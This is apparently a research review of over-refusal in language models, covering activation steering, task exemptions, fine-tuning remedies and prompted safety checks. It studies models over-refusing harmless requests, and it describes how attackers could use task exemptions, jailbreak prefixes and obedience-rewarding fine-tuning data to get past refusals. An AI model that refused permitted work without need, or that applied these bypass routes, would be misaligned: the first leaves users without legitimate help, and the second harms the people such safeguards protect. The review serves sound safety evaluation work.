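A gap in the training data doesn't predict which way a model will err, either. Chu and colleagues use the gap to explain why models translate harmful passages too readily, but Llama-3.1-8B refuses too readily. Without examples, a model has to extend what it learned elsewhere, so it might follow the instruction and translate everything, or react to alarming words and refuse. The gap could help explain why models differ so much on the same task, but some other feature of their training would have to explain why Llama became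 strict and Qwen3 lenient.

Chu and colleagues suggested the gap as a possible cause but did not test it. The two studies that retrained Llama models, one on translations and one on harmful documents, give better evidence that training data matters, because the retraining changed how readily the models worked on harmful text. To find out whether missing data caused the original pattern, researchers would have to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one copy's safety data would include harmful and harmless texts to translate, and then compare what the copies refuse.

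## How does a task exemption work, and who can trigger it?

A task exemption has to detect a listed task and then make the model less likely to refuse while doing it. SafeConstellations does both by reading and changing the model's activations. Maskey and colleagues used it to cut Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusals by nearly three quarters in their own tests. But anyone whose prompt resembles a listed task can trigger the exemption, and the researchers did not report how often the altered model complies with attacks.

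### Recognising the task and steering the reply

Maskey and colleagues first posted the method in August 2025 and published the final version in July 2026. It builds on their finding that prompts for the same task have similar activations, and that the refused ones lie a short distance from the answered ones. Shifting the activations of a refused translation request by that distance might get it answered. Researchers call this kind of change *steering*. It alters the activations while the model runs but leaves the model itself unchanged.

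The developer first collects examples of a task, some that the model answered and some that it wrongly refused. The software averages the activations of each group at each layer and subtracts one average from the other:

*v* = *m*(answered) − *m*(refused)

This vector is the reverse of the over-refusal vector, so adding it to a prompt's activations pushes the model towards answering. Four to eight examples of each kind were enough to add a new task, so a developer can extend the list with little data.

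Some layers separate the two groups better than others. The software scores each layer by

effectiveness = (length of *v* ÷ spread of the examples) × separation ratio

where the separation ratio measures how far apart the answered and refused groups stand. A long arrow between two tight groups scores well. The software keeps the five best layers for each task and steers at four of them. For translation on Llama, layers 14, 15, 18 and 20 each scored about 4.7 and the final layer scored 16.8. For decryption on Qwen1.5-7B, the best middle layers scored only about 1.5 and the final one 5.0, so steering had less to work with there.

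When a new prompt arrives, the software compares the prompt's activations with the stored averages by cosine similarity and finds the task that fits best. It steers the model only if its confidence in that task is at least 0.85 and the task is on the developer's list of benign tasks. Otherwise, the model runs as usual.

If both hold, the software changes the activations *h* at each chosen layer to

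*h′* = *h* + 0.3 × *κ* × *v*

The multiplier *κ* is 0.8 in early layers, 1.0 in middle layers and 1.2 in late layers. Another factor, omitted here, adjusts the strength based on how closely the prompt aligns with the stored pattern.

If a model had only two dimensions, and answered translations averaged (6, 2) while refused ones averaged (4, 4), *v* would be (2, −2). At a middle layer, a new translation prompt at the refused average would move from (4, 4) to (4.6, 3.4), which is 30% of the way to the answered average. The push at a late layer would cover 36% of the distance, and the pushes at four layers add up.

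The gate is harder to follow than the steering. The paper gives the confidence as a plain difference between cosines, without rescaling it. In the same example, the prompt's cosine is 1.00 with the refused translations and 0.89 with the answered ones. If the average for sentiment prompts were (1, 7), the prompt's cosine with it would be 0.80. These two values are 0.11 and 0.20 below 1.00, so both differences are far short of 0.85. For the difference to reach 0.85, the prompt would have to point along one stored average and be more than 80 degrees from the other, which is unlikely when both averages come from the same model doing similar work.

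The researchers report steering 85.4% of samples, which matches 41 of the 48 prompts that Llama over-refused in the test. So the software presumably rescales the difference. The paper doesn't give the conversion, so readers can't work out how unlike an ordinary translation a prompt can be and still trigger the exemption. The researchers chose the 0.85 threshold because it gave the best results on a sample. Their reported results are mainly about reducing over-refusal, so a developer worried about misuse might want a different threshold.

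### What the tests found

The next table shows Llama's over-refusals on the main test's 270 prompts under several versions of the method, with counts calculated from the published percentages. The last column gives the model's score on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Version | Over-refusals | Rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48 | 17.77% | 46.57% |
| Full method | 13 | 4.81% | 46.57% |
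| Steering at the final layer only | 16 | 5.92% | 46.57% |
| Steering at late layers only | 17 | 6.29% | 46.57% |
| No adjustment for the stored pattern | 18 | 6.64% | 46.57% |
| Strong steering, not specific to the task | 19 | 7.03% | 43.66% |
| Weak steering, not specific to the task | 45 | 16.66% | 39.20% |

The drop from 48 to 13 is far too large to be chance, but the differences between the versions that worked are much smaller. The full method beat steering at the final layer by three prompts and strong untargeted steering by six, so this test can't show that each part of the design is needed.

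Untargeted steering damages the model. Strong untargeted steering lowered the exam score, and two of its printed replies are nonsense. In one, the model was asked for a sentiment label and just repeated a single word. The scoring counted that reply as a direct answer because it wasn't a refusal. A fall in over-refusals therefore doesn't guarantee usable answers, although the printed replies from the full method do make sense.

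In one of those replies, Llama mistook the text it was given to analyze for an instruction, which is the kind of mistake the method corrects. When asked for the sentiment of a text about discouraging the hiring of disabled people, it replied that it could not design such a campaign. After steering, it called the sentiment negative and noted that the text promoted discrimination.

The unchanged MMLU score is weak evidence about the quality of replies when the gate is open. Exam questions aren't on the list of tasks, so the gate should stay shut and the model should answer exactly as before. The score was identical to two decimal places, as you'd expect if no steering took place, which suggests that the gate doesn't open for multiple-choice questions. Qwen's score also stayed the same, at 28.42%, but that is close to the 25% or so that guessing among four options would give.

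Results by task were uneven:

| Model and task | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, translation | 46.7% | 8.9% |
| Llama, sentiment | 36.4% | 18.2% |
| Qwen, decryption | 63.3% | 43.3% |

Translation improved most. Half of the sentiment refusals remained, even though a sentiment label is about the safest output a model can produce.

The Qwen figures are inconsistent. The model's over-refusals fell from 22 to 8 overall, while its refusal rate on decryption prompts fell from 63.33% to 43.33%. Those percentages require at least 30 decryption prompts, so the model would still have refused at least 13 of them, which is more than the overall total of 8. The two results can't describe the same set of prompts, so it is unclear how well the method works on Qwen.

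Some of the prompts used to build the method may also have been used to test it. In the appendix, Llama's layer scores are based on 48 over-refusals, 28 in translation and 20 in sentiment, and the test set also had 48. Qwen's decryption scores are based on 19 over-refusals, which is 63.33% of 30. This could be a coincidence, but if the prompts were the same, the researchers chose the layers partly using test data, and the improvement on new prompts would probably be smaller.

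The method added only about 0.2 seconds to a short reply. The appendix puts storage for five tasks at 847 megabytes, which looks like a mistake. Each task needs two averages of 4,096 numbers at each of five layers, so all five tasks should fit in less than one megabyte.

The paper doesn't report an attack success rate, meaning how often harmful requests succeed, once steering is available. The researchers say they want steered replies to remain safe, and they describe a second automated judge that checks replies for harmful content. Without that rate, their conclusion that the method preserves refusals of generic harmful inputs depends on the gate staying shut for those inputs.

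### The user can write the task

SafeConstellations needs access to a model's activations, so only someone running the model can install it. An attacker who runs Llama on their own computer gains nothing from an exemption like this, because they can already remove the model's refusals with the method that Arditi and colleagues published in 2024. The exemption matters for security when a company runs the model and strangers send it prompts.

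In a chat service, those strangers write the whole prompt, including the task. Someone who wants a harmful text translated can meet both conditions just by asking for a translation. The confidence threshold doesn't prevent this, because it guards against mistaking some other task for translation. Translating a harmful text is still translation, so the software should be about as confident as it would be with a recipe. Once both conditions are met, the push towards answering is the same whether the request comes from the town council clerk or from the person who wants to frighten the council. *Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a similar weakness in steering towards compliance generally, which did not separate benign from malicious requests.

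The gate is also poorly suited to the risk that Chu and colleagues studied, where the danger is in the supplied text rather than the task. If a developer had listed translation and summarization, a check on the task alone would pass the cases of both in their study.

Customers have less control over the task when the company writes the instruction itself. If its software only ever asks for a sentiment label, a customer can't choose translation instead. But customers can still put instructions into the text. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) gives the example of an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant to answer questions about the software's configuration, but might be asked for a diagnosis. In such a case, the company's fixed wording could still trigger the exemption. If SafeConstellations relies on the wording of the template, as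 the task classifier that Maskey and colleagues trained probably did, it will recognise a sentiment task even when the customer's text contains a different request.

The model might not then follow the customer's request, and might simply label it as negative. The 82 jailbreak prompts inside translation and sentiment tasks in the SafeConstellations data could test this, but the paper's conflicting standards for them make the results hard to interpret. If steering turned one of these refusals into an answer, that would be harmful under the paper's written rule on jailbreak prompts but would count towards the method's success in its formula.

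The refusal judge classifies any direct attempt to respond as a direct answer, so translating a jailbreak prompt and obeying it could receive the same label. Scoring them separately would remove part of the conflict. A developer deciding whether to install the exemption would need to know how often each occurs.

Decryption raises a similar problem. In their earlier work on encoded text, Maskey and colleagues wanted models to decode harmful questions but not give harmful answers. SafeConstellations puts decryption on the benign list whatever the hidden text contains, so its gate can't distinguish decoding a harmful question from answering it.

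Maskey and colleagues acknowledge that badly controlled steering could help people get round legitimate refusals. They reply that the software steers only when it recognises a task with high confidence and the application's developer has listed that task as benign. The developer is therefore responsible for deciding which tasks are safe.

That answer is reasonable for the setting they have in mind. The appendix describes structured applications with a few recurring tasks, and contrasts them with chatbots. A company that scores reviews could list only sentiment classification, fix the labels and discard the rest of the reply, so even a customer who fooled the gate would receive one word. The answer is much weaker for a translation service, because the developer can judge whether translation is usually benign but not what strangers will paste in. In their later paper, the researchers also recommend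 red-teaming (deliberately attacking the system) and testing for accidental activation before deploying the method.

Triggering a task exemption by mistake is more serious than triggering a refusal by mistake, because it weakens a safeguard instead of causing an unnecessary refusal. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) used a similar gate to add refusal when a prompt met a chosen condition. It checked the condition only once, while the model read the prompt, and then steered every word of the reply. A task exemption built that way would stay in force if the model finished translating a question and went on to answer it.

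### How many correct refusals were lost

The best available evidence on safety comes from the later paper, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Maskey and colleagues compared task-conditioned steering (the SafeConstellations method) with removing the refusal direction for every prompt.

| | Over-refusal | Harmful-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 55% | 65% |
| After removing the refusal direction | 25% | 20% |
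| After task-conditioned steering | 0% | 30% |

To compare the two, the researchers divide the drop in over-refusal by the drop in harmful-refusal. Removing the direction gives

(55 − 25) ÷ (65 − 20) = 30 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.67

and task-conditioned steering gives

(55 − 0) ÷ (65 − 30) = 55 ÷ 35 ≈ 1.57

A ratio above 1 means that the method reduced the rate of mistaken refusals by more percentage points than the rate of correct ones. Task-conditioned steering left fewer mistaken refusals and more correct refusals of harmful requests.

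It still removed more than half of the refusals of harmful prompts. The share of harmful prompts that Llama did not refuse rose from 35% to 70%. In a separate test of global removal, the paper reports that the attack success rate rose from 32% to 80%. That rate is 100% minus the refusal rate, so neither the 80% nor the 70% shows whether the replies contained anything dangerous.

A 35-point loss is surprising for a method that isn't supposed to change how the model handles harmful requests. The loss may be partly intended, because the paper's two kinds of refusal overlap. Refusing to translate a question about making a bomb could count as an over-refusal, because translation is a benign task. It could also count as a harmful-refusal, which the appendix defines as refusing a harmful prompt with or without a potentially harmful task.

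The paper's counts suggest that the overlap is large. For the original five tasks, it lists 34 harmful-refusals in translation, 32 in sentiment, 32 in rephrasing, and 3 each in decryption and answering from a document. The rows add up to 104, although the printed total is 75. Of those 104, 72 (69%) were in the four tasks the researchers call benign. If the comparison used the same mix, an exemption that worked perfectly on those four tasks would cut harmful-refusal from 65% to about 20%. The observed 30% would then not be evidence of a leak.

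If the harmful prompts were mostly direct requests, however, the gate should never have opened for them, and losing 35 points would be a serious failure. The comparison gives only one overall figure for harmful-refusal, so we can't tell which of these happened. We would need separate figures for harmful texts inside listed tasks, for rephrasing and for direct requests.

The numbers are also uncertain. The researchers ran each evaluation once and state that repeated runs would help. All six rates in the comparison are multiples of five, as they would be if each group had 20 prompts. With groups that small, the difference between harmful-refusal rates of 30% and 20% would be two prompts. The method eliminated over-refusal here but left 13 of 48 cases in the SafeConstellations test. A different sample could explain that difference. So could stronger steering, which might also have reduced the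 number of correct refusals.

Even if the rates are right, a ratio of 1.57 doesn't settle whether a company should use the method, because the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. Suppose that a share *p* of the prompts reaching the model are harmful, and that answering one of them does as much damage as *c* over-refusals. Task-conditioned steering breaks even when

0.55 × (1 − *p*) = 0.35 × *p* × *c*, so *p* = 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.35*c*)

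If answering a harmful prompt were as bad as refusing a harmless one, steering would be worthwhile until about 61% of prompts were harmful. If it were a hundred times as bad, steering would be worthwhile only until about 1.5% were. For a company that returns only sentiment labels, *c*, the harm of one harmful answer relative to one over-refusal, is probably close to zero, because labelling a threat does almost no damage. For a public translation service, *c* depends on the text. A translated insult might do less harm than an over-refusal, while translated weapon instructions could do far more harm than a hundred over-refusals.

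## Does reducing over-refusal weaken resistance to disguised requests?

Steering a small open model away from over-refusal usually makes it easier to trick. In the most direct experiment, steered models still refused most plainly worded harmful requests but answered many more of the same requests when they were disguised. The steering affected every prompt, not just those for certain tasks, so the result applies only indirectly to task exemptions. Retraining a model on better examples has so far harmed safety less, but there is little evidence on how well retrained models resist attacks.

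### Twenty-five known jailbreaks

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) compared five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, using 256 training examples for each method. The wanted replies answered harmless prompts, including some that only look harmful, and the unwanted replies refused those harmful-looking prompts.

Four of the methods find a vector and add it to the model's activations:

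- Difference in means works as it did for the refusal direction, but with wanted and unwanted replies as the two groups.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to tell the two groups apart, and its weights serve as the vector.
- Supervised steering adjusts the vector until the model becomes likely to write the wanted replies.
- Rank-1 representation fine-tuning combines a probe with supervised steering.

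Partial orthogonalisation removes a direction instead of adding one. It starts with an arrow *f* from harmless prompts to benign prompts that look harmful, and an arrow *t* from harmless prompts to truly harmful ones. After shrinking *t* to length 1, it calculates

*w* = *f* − *λ* (*f* · *t*) *t*

and removes *w* from the activations. If *f* is (3, 4), *t* is (1, 0) and *λ* is 1, then *w* is (0, 4), which has nothing in common with *t*. The model should then lose its aversion to harmless prompts that sound alarming and keep its aversion to harmful ones. A smaller *λ* leaves some of the shared part in *w*, so the model refuses less of everything.

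To measure safety, Goyal and Daumé used the filter model Llama Guard 2 to score how harmful the replies to harmful requests were. The safety score is 1 minus this harmfulness score. To test disguised requests, they put each of 25 known jailbreak prompts in front of each of 100 harmful requests, making 2,500 combinations. The table shows two of the five methods.

| Model | Steering | Benign prompts answered | Safety, plain requests | Safety, jailbroken requests |
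|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| | linear probe | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | partial orthogonalisation | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| | linear probe | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| | partial orthogonalisation | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| | linear probe | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| | partial orthogonalisation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
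| Gemma-2-2B | none | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| | linear probe | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| | partial orthogonalisation | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

The linear probe on Llama-8B reduced safety the most. Its safety score fell from 0.97 to 0.87 on plain harmful requests and from 0.55 to 0.25 on jailbroken ones. If the scores are read as shares of safe replies, harmful replies to the 2,500 jailbroken prompts rose from about 1,125 to 1,875. The probe also raised the share of benign prompts answered by 0.10, with a larger gain on the hard portion of OR-Bench, where the share rose from 43% to 75%.

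Partial orthogonalisation worked roughly as intended on plain requests, where safety rose slightly in three models and fell by 0.03 in Llama-8B. Under jailbreaks, safety fell by 0.10 in Gemma, the smallest drop from any method, but by 0.25 in Llama-8B, a larger drop than two of the other methods caused. In Qwen it fell by 0.12. Only supervised steering caused a smaller drop there, but it also made Qwen answer slightly fewer benign prompts on OR-Bench than before and lowered its score on the MMLU exam questions from 0.62 to 0.33.

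Reducing over-refusal weakened safety under jailbreaks much more in some models than in others. With the linear probe, Llama-3B answered 29 percentage points more benign prompts and lost 8 points of safety under jailbreaks, while Llama-8B answered 10 points more and lost 30 points of safety. The methods that helped most with benign prompts also tended to reduce safety under jailbreaks the most. This pattern was weak in Llama-3B but appeared within each of the other three models.

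Four of the five methods come in two versions. The version described so far includes an explicit constraint, which adds refusals of harmful requests to the examples of wanted behaviour. Goyal and Daumé also ran these methods without the constraint and found similar results. Excluding supervised steering, the average loss of safety under jailbreaks was about 0.17 with or without the constraint. For supervised steering, the constraint reduced the loss but also removed much of the improvement on benign prompts.

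A standard safety test that uses only plain requests can miss a loss of resistance to jailbreaks. On Llama-8B, rank-1 fine-tuning without the constraint left safety on plain requests at 0.97 but reduced safety under jailbreaks from 0.55 to 0.28.

### Why the disguise matters

Goyal and Daumé attribute the pattern to where prompts lie in activation space. They plotted Qwen's activations at one layer and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak prefix lay much closer to harmless prompts than plain harmful requests did. Shifting activations to make the model answer harmless prompts therefore also affects harmful requests with similar activations.

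Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever an internal score is above zero. A plain harmful request scores 5, while a jailbroken one and a harmless question about a prop knife both score 1. Steering subtracts 2 from every score. The model now answers the question about the knife, as intended, but also the jailbroken request. It still refuses the plain request, which scores 3.

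This example needs no special link between steering and disguise, because steering pushes every prompt equally. The figures for the linear probe on Llama-8B fit it surprisingly well. Steering multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by about 5 on plain requests (from 3% to 13%) and by about 4 on jailbroken ones (from 45% to 75%). It multiplied the odds of answering a benign prompt by 3 or 4, depending on the test set. The rise in harmful replies looks much worse under jailbreaks mainly because the model was already close to answering those requests.

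Other results don't fit a uniform push. All five methods made Gemma slightly safer on plain harmful requests and less safe on jailbroken ones. Partial orthogonalisation had the same effect on Qwen. In these cases the steering changed how the model handled the disguise, as Goyal and Daumé's account would predict. Their plot is only suggestive, though, because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two. It also doesn't show that the prompts closest to the harmless ones were the ones the model began answering after steering.

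How they chose the steering strength probably contributed too. For each method, they used only plain requests and picked the strength that gave the largest gap in compliance between benign and harmful prompts. This guards against losing safety on plain requests but ignores jailbreaks. Including jailbroken requests at this stage could help, but the researchers warn that it might not protect against new attacks. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which they cite as an example of this approach, steers models towards refusal and reports defence rates of 94% to 100% across several attacks in one set of results.

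Cao, Yang and Zhao's *SCANS* instead chooses the steering direction separately for each prompt. It uses the model's activations to detect whether a request is harmful, then steers towards refusal if it is and away from refusal if it isn't. On Llama-2-7B, this cut refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 58% to 9.2%, while refusals of unsafe ones fell only from 100% to 93.5%. The main safety tests used undisguised harmful requests. If a disguise makes the activations look harmless, a system like this could steer the model towards answering requests it should refuse.

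### From jailbreaks to tasks

Goyal and Daumé's experiment differs from a task exemption in two ways. They steered the model on every prompt, whereas SafeConstellations steers only when it detects a listed task. They also disguised requests with general jailbreak prompts rather than ordinary instructions such as "translate this".

The first difference favours task exemptions. A jailbreak prompt that doesn't resemble translation or sentiment analysis should not trigger the exemption, so the model would be no easier to trick. The second difference is harder to assess, because a harmful request wrapped in an exempted task includes the instruction that triggers the exemption. Maskey and colleagues found that Llama's activations group mainly by task, so a request to translate a threat probably produces activations close to those for a request to translate a recipe. If so, a push towards answering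 translations will move both, much as it moves harmless and jailbroken requests.

A successful jailbreak also draws on the model's own knowledge, which a faithful translation doesn't, so the losses under jailbreaks don't measure the uplift from exempting translation from refusals. They would better indicate what happens if steering leads the model to answer a harmful question it was only supposed to translate.

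*Steering Externalities* tests something somewhat closer to an ordinary task: steering models to reply in JSON, a structured format that software can read. Although this goal has nothing to do with refusal, steering Llama-2-7B towards it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%, while raising the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%. Under an automated attack that repeatedly rewrites each request to try to get it through, the success rate rose from 77% to 88.75%.

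This is probably because refusal depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. A reply that opens with a JSON bracket is already past the point where "I'm sorry" would usually appear, and the model bases each later word on what it has written so far. The researchers found that steering changed the model's word probabilities most at the start of the reply, which fits this explanation. An exemption that makes a model begin with a translation or a list of keywords could have a similar side effect.

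They also steered models towards compliance in general, which weakened safety much more than Goyal and Daumé found on plain requests. Steering reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to zero, but it raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The vector came only from benign instructions, each paired with a refusal and a compliant reply, so nothing in its construction protected correct refusals. A preliminary version that included harmful prompts did less damage, whereas the similar constraint that Goyal and Daumé tried mostly made little difference under jailbreaks.

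None of these experiments tested whether relaxing refusals only for certain tasks lets disguised harmful requests through. *Steering Externalities* changed the format of replies to every prompt, rather than only for certain tasks. SafeConstellations limited its steering by task but did not report an attack success rate.

### Removing the damaging part of a vector

A steering vector might weaken refusal because it happens to overlap with the directions that control refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found this overlap and used it to explain why steering changes how often attacks succeed. Subtracting the refusal direction from the vector helps only a little.

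In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Li and Kasneci (2026) search for a better direction to subtract from the steering vector. They remove it as Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from activations, then rescale the vector to its original length. They aim to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one, without losing the steering's intended effect or adding refusals of benign prompts. Whenever a candidate direction breaks either of the last two conditions, the software raises the penalty for breaking it. To keep the search simple, they measure refusal by the probability of words such as "sorry" and "cannot" among the first four tokens of a reply.

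The search used harmful requests in plain form and under three standard jailbreaks. The researchers then tested the corrected vectors on all of these and on three kinds of attack not used in the search. The table gives the attack success rate, averaged over the seven conditions and three steered behaviours. The last column gives the worst single case for the corrected vector.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Corrected vector | Corrected vector, worst case |
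|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% | 20.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% | 8.3% |

The correction worked well, including against attacks left out of the search, and the steering mostly kept its intended effect. On Llama, the worst case fell from 51.2% with the original vector to 8.3% after the correction, which is still above the unsteered model's 4.7%. The correction takes about 90 minutes on one processor for the smaller models.

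But the three behaviours Li and Kasneci steered were corrigibility (accepting correction from people), power-seeking and self-awareness. They did not steer against over-refusal, where separating the useful part of a vector from the damaging part should be harder. A power-seeking vector can still change power-seeking after losing its effect on refusal, but a vector against over-refusal has to change refusal, so the correction could remove part of the effect the developer wanted.

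Their own results for Llama suggest this too. At the standard steering strength, the original vectors unintentionally reduced refusals of XSTest's safe prompts by an average of 4.1 percentage points across the three behaviours. After the correction, the average reduction was only 0.6 points, so most of it disappeared along with the damage to safety. The evidence is weak because XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, and four points is about ten of them. The two Qwen models showed almost no such reduction even before the correction, so they can't confirm the pattern.

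The corrections also differ from one vector to another. The researchers averaged the directions they had learned for the three behaviours and removed the average from a vector for a fourth, sycophancy, but this undid only a little over half of the damage. An exemption with a separate vector for each task would probably need a separate correction for each one, and a new check for mistaken refusals. The check matters because, in one test on Llama, running the search without either of its two conditions raised refusals of benign prompts by 50 percentage points.

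### Retraining instead of steering

A developer can also reduce refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further. Earlier work found that fine-tuning on general collections of harmless instructions can weaken a model's refusals, perhaps because the model learns to follow every instruction. In 2023, Qi and colleagues measured a harmful response rate of 16.1% in Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a popular collection of such instructions.

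Eiras, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Do as I do (Safely)*, tested whether narrower training has the same effect. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on seven datasets with definite right answers, such as multiple-choice questions, sentence completion and school mathematics. When they trained on each dataset in its usual format, the model still refused every request in a standard set of harmful instructions. On a second set of harmful questions, it gave harmful answers less often than before training.

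The danger came from deliberate misuse of the training. When the researchers recast the same harmless data in a form that rewarded obedience, the rate of harmful responses to harmful instructions rose by at least 25 percentage points for six of the seven datasets. OpenAI's moderation software flagged no more than 0.61% of the altered examples in any dataset, so a company that screened its customers' training data for toxic content would have noticed very little. GPT-3.5, which they tested on only one dataset, gave harmful responses 0.19% of the time after ordinary training and 56% of the time after the most damaging version.

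Their remedy is to mix in refusal examples that another model has rewritten to match the format and style of the customer's data. On GPT-3.5, this brought the rate back to 0% for every version of the data, while ordinary safety examples left it at 24% for the most damaging version. Format seems to matter more than quantity. With Llama 2, harmful responses usually stayed below 5% when matched examples made up 1% of the training data. In one setting, they stayed above 40% even when unmatched examples made up half of the data. However, matched examples also tended to cause more refusals of safe XSTest prompts than the other remedies did, although the refusal rate was still lower than the original model's 78%.

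These models are old, but the finding is relevant to exemptions that developers train into a model, such as the one for translation in *Translate, then Detect*. It suggests that training for a narrow task need not weaken refusal elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because a multiple-choice answer is much more limited than a translation, and the datasets contained almost no toxic text. The remedy may transfer better than the finding. If a developer trains a model to translate alarming texts, the examples that teach it to refuse should probably also be written as translation requests, because refusals learned from ordinary questions may not carry over to that format.

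In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) design training specifically to reduce over-refusal. They had language models write 16,000 prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, and kept only those that at least one model refused. The sample answers explain which reading of the question is safe, answer that reading in detail, and say what would be concerning about a harmful reading.

Adding 1,300 of these examples to 12,000 general ones raised Llama-3-8B's score for handling benign prompts from 57% to 99% on the project's own test set and from 45% to 65% on the hard portion of OR-Bench. The OR-Bench gain is probably more representative, since the project's test prompts came from the same process as its training prompts. Scores on four sets of harmful requests stayed the same or rose slightly.

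The scoring method makes this kind of training look better than it is. A careful partial answer counts as a success on a benign prompt, because the model has helped, and on a harmful prompt, because it has withheld dangerous details. A model that gave only such answers would get full marks on both kinds of prompt. These answers may be good in a conversation, but they would be useless to a company that needs a complete translation or a single label.

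Unlike many studies of over-refusal, FalseReject tested its trained models against attacks. It used three established types, including one that starts the model's reply for it, and found that the training maintained or improved resistance to all of them. In two of three model families, the training also changed token probabilities well beyond the first five tokens, much more than the developers' own safety training had. That could explain the better resistance, because a model that can still refuse partway through a reply depends less on opening with a refusal.

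The researchers started from base models, which have had no safety training, and compared general training with and without their examples. They did not test relaxing a finished model that refuses too much, which is the case that matters most for an exemption. None of the three attacks hides a harmful request inside an ordinary task, either.

Other training methods are also meant to reduce over-refusal without losing safety. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) gives malicious examples different weights during training and adds context to the sample refusals, so that the model can learn what justified each one. It reports a better balance between safety and over-refusal. POROver, which *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (2026) cites among earlier remedies, generates extra training answers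 and teaches the model to prefer some over others. A good balance on plain requests is weak evidence that either method holds up against disguised ones, since several of the steered models also had a good balance and still failed under jailbreaks.

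## Can a model judge the content and the output instead of the task?

A model can do this to some extent. Six models translated far fewer hateful passages when told to check the text first, and OpenAI has improved its models' replies to harmful and ambiguous requests without making them refuse more harmless ones. Neither approach exempts any task. The model decides each case by considering the text it is given or what its own reply would contain. It could therefore refuse to translate a weapons manual but agree to translate an insulting post, which a list of exempted tasks can't do. But it can't tell apart two people who send the same post.

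### Asking for a check first

The simplest design adds a sentence or two to the prompt. Chu and colleagues gave six models the 94 hateful passages to translate under three instructions. In one, they only set the task. In another, they told the model to skip any safety check. In the third, they told it to think step by step and check the passage before doing the task. Human annotators judged the results.

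The check cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful translations from 94 to 26 and left Gemma, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo with at most four each. Telling models to skip the check made little difference except to GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate rose by 23 points. Perhaps GPT-4 Turbo had been doing some checking by default.

The instruction told the models to check the text and then carry on. It never told them to refuse, but they usually did when the text failed the check. Each model followed its own verdict on the text more than 93.5% of the time. If that figure covers the same 94 passages, GPT-3.5 Turbo acted against its verdict at most six times, so at least 20 of its 26 failures came after it had judged a hateful passage acceptable. A firmer instruction to obey the check would not have prevented those failures.

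The agreement figure is less impressive than it sounds because every passage was hateful. A model that called everything harmful and refused everything would score 100%. Without harmless passages in the test, we don't know how many legitimate translations the check would block. Chu and colleagues say over-refusal does not occur in their work because the material is so severe, but they accept that it could occur with milder material, such as an explanation of a discriminatory term.

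Gupta and Tanwisuth found that standing instructions mostly changed how readily models refused and did much less to help them tell unsafe requests from safe ones. If a safety check works the same way, it will bring back some of the over-refusal that exemptions are meant to remove.

Even a flawless check would be useless to content moderators if it always led to a refusal, because they need translations of the posts it would catch.

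The test was also fairly easy, because hate led to the fewest harmful responses of the ten categories in the main study, an average of 0.88 out of nine tasks, compared with 4.81 for graphic violence. The passages had no surrounding text. Several models translated hateful text more often when harmless text surrounded it, and the researchers didn't test whether a check would still find it there. All six models date from 2024 or earlier.

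### Training refusal across tasks

A developer can also train a model to notice harmful text without being reminded. In work on cross-task defence, Fu and colleagues collected 2,000 harmful documents, averaging about 700 tokens, and had a cautious version of Llama 2 write a refusal for each. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2 on 20,000 harmless examples and between 10 and 2,000 of these refusals.

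The method has no reward model. Training simply raises the total

Σ log *p*(answer | harmless prompt) + Σ log *p*(refusal | task, harmful document)

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the sample reply. The second sum teaches the model to refuse when an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a summary, comes with a harmful document. The first sum is there to stop it from refusing everything.

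The next table shows how often the models did three kinds of work after training with 500 refusals. In the "one task" rows, all 500 refusals used the task being tested. In the "five tasks" rows, the researchers divided the refusals equally among summarizing, translating, analyzing sentiment, restoring capital letters and writing the next sentence.

| Model | Refusals trained on | Harmful documents, capitals restored | Harmless documents summarised | News articles summarised |
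|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | one task | 74% | 92% | 82% |
| Llama 1 | five tasks | 20% | 83% | 29% |
| Llama 2 | one task | 75% | 93% | 97% |
| Llama 2 | five tasks | 30% | 87% | 96% |

Training with refusals spread over five tasks worked reasonably well for Llama 2. The share of harmful documents it processed fell from 75% to 30%, and it still summarised nearly all the news articles. After the same training, Llama 1 refused far too often and summarised only 29 of 100 ordinary news stories.

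The choice of harmless examples may partly explain this. They came from Alpaca, whose instructions are mostly short, while the refusals all involved long documents, so Llama 1 could have learned to refuse long documents. Eiras and colleagues found that safety examples work better when they match the format of a customer's data. Harmless examples probably need to match the format of the harmful ones for the same reason.

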